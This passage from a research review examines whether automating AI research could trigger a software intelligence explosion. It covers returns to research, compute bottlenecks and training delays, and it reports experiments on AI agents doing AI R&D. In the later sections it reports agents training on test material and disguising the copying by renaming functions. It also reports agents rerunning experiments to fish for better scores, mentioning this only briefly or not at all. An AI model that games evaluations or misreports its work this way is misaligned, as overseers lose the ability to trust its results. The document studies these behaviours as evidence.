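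The feedback loop adds little to the 60% chance of three years' overall progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for half of recent progress, so progress that fast requires software to improve at six times its recent rate. Their range for the initial speed-up gives about a 60% chance of that even if progress never accelerates further. The loop matters more for shorter bursts. The chance of three years' progress within four months is 41% in the full model, but about 21% if progress stays at its initial speed.

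The most important number in the forecast is therefore an assumption about what happens when automation is complete. Even a speed-up that arrived in a single day would make progress faster without causing an immediate jump in capability. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the speed-up builds over five years, returns to research are higher, and there is more room for improvement. The chance of three years' progress in one year was almost the same, at 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%.

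Both Forethought papers extrapolate gradual improvements, and Eth and Davidson point out that their argument does not depend on discontinuous jumps. The models are therefore of little use for estimating the chance that someone discovers a far better algorithm.

### More tasks, done more cheaply

Davidson and Houlden treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible. It would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

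Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much useful work a chip can do on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, even though most people would call it an increase in capability.

The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The model describes this with a number σ, which is 0 if tasks cannot replace one another at all and rises towards 1 as they become easier to substitute. Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research output can be at most

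1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could produce alone. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90% of them.

If AI needs less compute to run but learns no new tasks, research output approaches this limit and then stalls, because people cannot keep up with the rest of the work. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute as before, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. A software intelligence explosion needs fast enough progress in both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do.

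This makes it harder for one sudden invention to set off an explosion. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and already supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff. If a new algorithm made AI ten times as efficient overnight, Tadepalli's formula implies that total research output would rise by only about 27%.

Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

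capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

For efficiency, Tadepalli averaged four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a given AI result falls, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of using openly available models. The weighted average was about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Staff numbers at frontier labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the efficiency returns were 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

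Capability was harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of research tasks that shows how much of each one AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon instead, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli then used the human completion times for METR's tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

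The horizon had been doubling every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. The capability returns were estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. By these estimates, AI is learning new tasks more than fast enough for an explosion, but its efficiency is improving barely fast enough.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, varying the uncertain inputs within ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which would produce an explosion. In 37% only the capability returns were high enough, in 7% only the efficiency returns were, and in the other 7% neither was. The 49% is a share of simulations run with those ranges, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion.

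Small changes to the data can move the efficiency returns across the threshold. One of the four estimates, from Gundlach and colleagues, includes only savings that do not depend on scale and is much lower than the others. Leaving it out would raise the returns from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting the growth in computing power for experiments as research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, would lower the returns to about 0.8.

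The capability returns have more room for error, but they depend on only 15 METR tasks that took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to all tasks longer than one hour, the returns would have been about 1.4. A bigger concern is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Models may take over that kind of work much faster than they learn to choose good research questions.

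The model also leaves out two possible routes to faster progress. In the model, AI never takes over every task, and research taste better than any human's counts only as greater efficiency. Tadepalli's result is therefore most useful for the period before full automation, when people still do some essential work.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

A lab has to build a better AI system and put it to work before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that most models leave it out. The standard equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately.

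The delay slows progress considerably. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, if the lab updates its AI researchers only once every six months, its software after three years is about 42 times as good as at the start. With continuous updates, it would be about 1,800 times as good.

Updates also turn a smooth curve into steps. In this example, the first new system is 1.65 times as good as the one it replaces, and the sixth is 2.17 times as good. The steps grow gradually, so none stands out from the pattern.

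Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and capability stays finite however much each generation adds.

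Progress can still be faster than exponential under such a limit. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth keeps speeding up, but capability never becomes infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth more realistic than the curves in the standard model that become infinite.

Ord thinks a lower limit on the generation time is very likely. With such a limit, progress might accelerate for a while as AI replaces slow human work, settle into a much faster exponential trend, and finally level off. This makes infinite growth less plausible but does not rule out change that is dangerously fast for society. If AI made research ten times as fast and progress never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

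Measuring r above 1 for a few years would not prove that an explosion was under way, because later improvements might be much harder to find, and measuring it below 1 would not rule one out. Ord suggests tracking how r changes over time and how far labs can shorten each generation. The choice of capability measure also matters, because METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR tests without error, even though the model might still be poor at other kinds of work.

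### When AI also improves the chips

So far the stock of chips has been fixed. If it grows, the number of AI researchers depends on both the chips and the software, and the growth rate becomes

g = c C^λ A^(λ−β)

where *C* is the amount of computing power. More chips can make up for weak returns to software research. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 13%. An increase of 19% in computing power over the same period would cancel the slowdown. With software doubling every six months, that means about 41% more computing power a year.

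The increase could come from spending more on chips, but AI could also help design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues study this wider loop by modeling the economy as a network in which progress in one field helps research in others. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow everything else.

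Hardware research has had high returns in the past. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative spending on it halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that both figures may be too high. A lab can use improved software almost immediately, but a better chip design usually takes years to help AI research because manufacturers must make the chips and companies must install them. The hardware loop could therefore keep an acceleration going for longer, but is unlikely to start a sudden one.

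## Whether computing power would cause a jump or prevent one

A lab could skip several steps of the usual trend without waiting for better chips if it suddenly got many more of the existing ones. It might rent a large cluster or move chips from other work into a single training run. But a shortage of computing power could also hold progress back. If AI researchers multiply much faster than chips, most of them may be unable to test their ideas.

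### Who has the chips

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Under the method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
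|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so its computing power has roughly quadrupled each year.

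According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips. The rest did work such as choosing what people see on social media and running smaller developers' models. Ownership is more concentrated, as Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use.

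These figures imply a limit to how far ahead a lab could get by acquiring chips. If OpenAI had taken over the chips of the other four labs in December 2025, its computing power would have risen about 3.5-fold, equal to 11 months of its own growth. If it had taken over every AI chip in operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's central estimate, the rise would have been ninefold, or 19 months of growth.

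Actual deals are much smaller. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 had a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic had in total the previous December. But a lab that quadruples its computing power every year increases it by a quarter in about two months.

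### Putting everything into one run

A lab could get a larger jump by reassigning chips it already has to final training. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development. The share for research and development was higher in 2024, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10% of that year's research and development computing budget, or $500 million out of $5 billion, paid for the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Final training accounted for 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

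So OpenAI could in principle have made its final training ten times as large in 2024 by giving up all other research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report a relationship that converts this into capability on the public Epoch Capabilities Index:

gain in index points = 6.5 × ln(increase in training compute)

A tenfold increase in computing power gives 15 points. The frontier has been gaining 15.5 points a year, so the resulting model would be almost a year ahead of trend.

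However, that calculation uses a whole year's computing for training. A three-month run could use only about a quarter of that, or 2.5 times as much as all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024. That gives a gain of about six points, or four to five months of progress. The advantage over any single earlier run would be larger, because several models shared the 10% of computing that went to final runs. Taking the chips that serve users could add up to 4.5 points, but would cut off most of the company's income. Cloud companies also use some of those chips to run the labs' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may be unable to move that computing to research.

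A lab could therefore produce a jump of several months this way, about the size of the one Anthropic made with Claude Mythos Preview. The jump could be bigger if the lab also had a method that works better at larger scale. But the lab could do this only once, because after most of its chips have gone into one run, the next run can grow only as fast as its total supply of chips. It would also have fewer new ideas to use in the next run, because it stopped its experiments. And it would risk a year's budget on a recipe nobody had tested at anything like that size.

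### Why construction smooths the trend

The more new computing power a lab wants, the longer it takes to get. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to a few thousand chips almost immediately but needs about six months to buy tens of thousands. A data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years, one large enough to need its own power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year.

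Investors smooth growth further by paying for one stage at a time and checking the returns before they pay for the next. Rivals can also see a large data centre going up and start their own. One exception was xAI, which built the first version of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. But those chips were a small share of the world's total, and they did not put xAI far ahead of other labs.

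Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the labs down soon, but that has not happened yet. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry builds because they rent chips that might otherwise have gone to others. At the end of 2025, they used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world supply, their share will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than factories make chips, and a sudden gain from renting would become much harder.

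### A hundred times as many researchers

Scarce chips are less likely to stop AI researchers from speeding up progress if thinking can replace some experiments. A researcher who thinks harder about an idea may need fewer tests to find out whether it works. But if every idea needs the same large test, extra researchers would only make the wait for chips longer.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the σ in Tadepalli's model, applied here to chips and researchers instead of research tasks. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, which means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, so that a shortage of either one sets a limit on output. A common formula is

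research output = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. Suppose that *L* rises to 100 while the chips stay the same:

| σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
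| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

A limit on research output would still allow a period of very fast progress. At σ = 0.83, research could eventually go 32 times as fast as before. But it could not keep accelerating, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find after adding researchers stopped helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1 and a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. With σ above 1, an explosion requires only the usual condition, that returns to research effort (r) are greater than 1.

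### Evidence from the labs' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and the computing used to train models. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff over those years. If each lab responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests the two are substitutes. In the equation

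ln(research computation / staff) = σ × ln(pay / price of computation) + constant

σ is the strength of that response. The estimate was 2.58, which would let AI researchers speed up progress a great deal without new chips.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw computation. A lab may have to test an idea on a model not much smaller than the one it plans to train, and those models have grown enormously. If computation falls to a tenth of its old price while the largest model needs 100 times as much of it, a test at 1% of full size costs ten times what it did before. By this measure, the labs' experiments became more expensive, yet the labs spent a growing share of their money on them, as people do when they cannot substitute something else. When training compute was added to the equation to account for the growth in model size, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not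 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Labs don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. The second version's equation already accounts for training compute, so under this assumption it has only staff numbers left to explain. Its near-zero result therefore means little more than that hiring did not follow relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed a lot over time. Denain and Wu's later figures also suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training, although the two sources may define "training" differently.

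The first version has problems too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, which means computing power would be a bottleneck. The bottleneck would be mild, since under the formula above, research with unlimited researchers would still go about 300 times as fast.

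Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a lab could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Could AI researchers get more out of each chip?

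In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop an explosion until its late stages. Sceptics had used a σ of about 0.7 from studies of American factories, which implies that software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Davidson replies that these studies observe roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter or faster ones.

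Davidson's most important reply is that experiments can be made to use less computation. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the example with σ = 0.71, a hundred times as many researchers raised output only 3.9-fold. If they also found ways to run each experiment with a tenth of the computation, output would rise 24-fold. The reduction in computation per experiment can therefore matter more than the exact value of σ.

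Davidson offers evidence against the sceptical reply that low-compute experiments on weak models don't count. He points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

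This argument is weaker for a single lab. A lab that increases its budgets for training and experiments together can still run as many large tests as before. Apart from final training, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would have been enough for about 900 tests, each using 1% as much computing as all of its final training. OpenAI therefore had room for many fairly large experiments, so its progress is little evidence of what would happen if a hundred times as many researchers had to share them. Small tests can also miss ideas whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Chinchilla rule.

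Davidson also expects automated researchers to choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. He cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that choosing experiments well could save a lot of computing. Matching the best human would bring that gain only once, however. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers would have to keep improving at choosing experiments.

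Some useful research needs very few chips. For example, an agent needs only minutes to test a faster version of the low-level code that runs on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, but such work may soon reach a limit. If that code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if two processes each use half of the computation in training, and AI nearly eliminates the computation that one of them needs, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows as the unimproved part comes to account for most of the computation. A short spurt might look like a jump to outsiders.

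Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that chips would then make little difference early on. But by his own formula, a thousand times as much research labour raises output 32-fold if σ is 1 and only about 10-fold if it is 0.83, so at the lower value the shortage of chips would already have cut the speed by two-thirds. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that training efficiency rises at least 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware.

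AI systems that do research also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9%, although it seems to be rising.

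Their model also gives a rough idea of how many chips this might take. Fairly old estimates suggest that a one-point gain is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI researcher. At the high end of that range, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

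Growth in the stock of chips would relieve the shortage. In a simple simulation using Davidson and colleagues' network model, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other fields leads to explosive growth within six years. But six years is long enough to build data centres and even chip factories, so the simulation describes an acceleration and does not support a sudden jump. Tadepalli's model produced an explosion in 49% of simulations, but that figure does not account for limits on experiment or training compute, which Tadepalli left for future research.

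### The time that training takes

More chips would not remove every delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this delay matters.

In Davidson's central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. But the whole cycle goes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. A lab can halve training time by using one more doubling to train an equally good model faster, rather than a better model in the same time. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

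The delay is much greater if automation arrives suddenly. Davidson also simulated a lab that has just automated its research and still needs 30 or 100 days for its first training run. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite capability, which in reality would mean reaching some other limit first:

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
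|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If automation is sudden, the lab starts with training runs designed for a slower pace of research, which it would have had time to shorten if automation had been gradual. Retraining therefore slows progress most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

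Long training runs can also make progress look more sudden from outside. Suppose software research becomes ten times as fast while each run still takes three months. During one run, researchers discover improvements that would once have taken two and a half years, and all of them can go into the next model.

A lab can avoid some of this delay, because not every improvement requires a new base model. Better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect almost immediately, and Davidson's retraining figures don't include them. OpenAI got 18 months of gains from further training on a single base model. A very fast burst of progress would probably have to rely on such improvements, and nobody knows how far they could go before a lab had to train a new base model.

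### How many researchers can work at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that successive doublings of the number of researchers cannot all speed up progress by the same proportion, although most models of an explosion assume they do. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it.

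AI research has the same problem. Suppose a project needs 100 experiments of one week each. If none depends on another, a lab with enough chips can finish them all in a week. If they come in 20 rounds, each planned from the results of the last, the project takes 20 weeks no matter how many chips and researchers the lab has. Faster chips would shorten each round, but more of the same chips would not.

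The researchers also have to divide up the work without repeating one another. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together. If a lab's tools can coordinate only 10,000 agents, it gains nothing by running a million. Coordination matters more when the agents are copies of one model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

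Progress after full automation then depends on how quickly coordination tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may speed up once and then stop accelerating.

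Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion of technology. AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start work with everything the others know and can read all of their code and results. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore cause a large, one-time increase in the number who can usefully work at once. This could suddenly speed up research, even if the limit on that number later slowed it again.

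Nobody has yet measured where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time. If a group of 1,000 did only slightly better than a group of 100, researchers could improve the agents' coordination tools and see whether the larger group then did much better.

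## Experiments on AI systems that do AI research

Trammell suggests having groups of agents work on training a small language model more efficiently, a problem already commonly used to test how well a single agent does research. The result is easy to grade by timing the training. But researchers at a lab also have to decide which problems to study, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. Recent experiments have tested AI systems on these decisions too, and the systems did worst when they had the most to decide for themselves.

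### Fixed goals

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model, with instructions to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

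The comparison between models is sound, because they all did the same task. The comparison with people is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how far a person could get in a week. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against expecting a similar gain in real training.

Agents gain much less on code that people have already worked hard to improve. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, contestants have set 77 records since May 2024 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements credited partly to AI. It also describes an agent that spent about two days on Karpathy's nanochat and tried about 700 changes. About 20 of them helped, and together they improved training time by about 11%, or roughly half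 a percent each. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real and had not been found in earlier work by hand.

Agents can also win these contests. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun, some lasting eight days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists Prime Intellect's work on the speedrun among the cases in which agents have beaten expert humans. But Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from such contests would help train real models. The results also need checking, as the title of another report suggests: *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. "SOTA" means the best result so far, and "specification gaming" means exploiting loopholes in the rules.

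In practice, agents usually work alongside people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot used only one task, and because nobody worked without AI, it measured only the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the total gain from using AI.

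*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a base model, which has had only its main training run, and was told to raise the model's score on one test. The agent had ten hours, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code, training data or suggested method. The researchers used four small base models and seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and creative writing. They compared the agents' models with the finished versions that the base models' developers had released.

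The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain was probably easy to achieve, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples was enough on its own to raise the average to 18.1%. All the agents relied mainly on the standard method of training on example answers, and spent their time adjusting the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of its tasks.

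Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Skill | Base model | After training by GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (writing exact commands for other software) | 0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Coding | 6.1% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 4.9% | 30.5% | 33.3% |
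| Creative writing | 0.4% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.5% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developers' version. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four base models, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is for one base model and the second is an average for four.

The developers used far more computing power than the agents, but they had to produce one model that was good at many things, while each agent trained for a single test. This helps explain why Sol beat the developers at function calling, where success has a narrow and exact definition.

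Some agents cheated. An AI judge raised 12 flags across Opus 4.6's 84 runs, mostly because the agent had trained on material from the test. In one case the agent had renamed functions in the copied problems, which made the copying harder to spot. A flagged run counted as no improvement, but any cheating the judge missed would have inflated the scores.

### An open problem with a clear score

An agent can make considerable progress on PostTrainBench with publicly available methods. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

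In this experiment, the weak model's own performance set a floor. The strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between them each method recovered:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a score of 70% would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

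Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The difference in hours may not matter to a lab that can buy agents' time more easily than it can hire experts. But the result doesn't show that the agents had better ideas than the people, or learned more from each experiment.

A more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that can check a score repeatedly may find methods that suit the models and data in the test but work poorly elsewhere. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

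The agents succeeded with their own hypotheses, so a lack of ideas isn't the only thing holding agents back elsewhere. A quick and reliable score lets agents make up for poor choices by trying many things. The mathematical results of 2026 had the same advantage.

### Inventing a training method

Agents did much worse when they had to invent a training method and each test of an idea was slow and noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment called InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose a technique from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one chip, to find a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

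Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. That result may understate the underlying model's ability because, as Kirgis and colleagues note, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

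Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, so a useless method can seem to help. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A lab using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

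Epoch AI also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to build it too but gave up after several bad results. Even with the paper's full text, Fable 5 did not match the original result. So the models had trouble both finding the idea and carrying it out. As another example of weak execution, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

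The main weakness of InnovationEval is that it compares the models' results with a single published success. Many human teams try to improve training methods, and the ones that fail rarely publish. A typical human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. The experiment is good evidence that these models cannot reliably produce a useful new method, but it doesn't show how far they are behind an ordinary human researcher.

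### Research without a score

Answers to many research questions can't be scored automatically, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 did well enough in review for acceptance at a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, partly because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

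Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a "shadow evaluation". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and had the people who wrote the paper grade its answer. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. The evaluation used two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other looked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

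Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and access to chips for experiments. The authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent handled the engineering well. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand, 9 had expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix. Its first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas.

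The agent began to struggle when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had about 110 hours left. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this reasoning "a huge leap". A separate AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agent's drafts, often for the same reasons the authors later gave. The agent responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning its experiments, and it finished both projects with more than half of its running budget unspent.

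Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The system also had only six days, far less time than the original authors had. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design or their reading of the results. However, they published the reviews and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. Sol made many of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

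### Choosing what to do next

Chan and colleagues cite other research that tested judgement separately from the rest of the work, in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would work. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, because a model might be good at such predictions but poor at deciding what to do when its own idea runs into problems.

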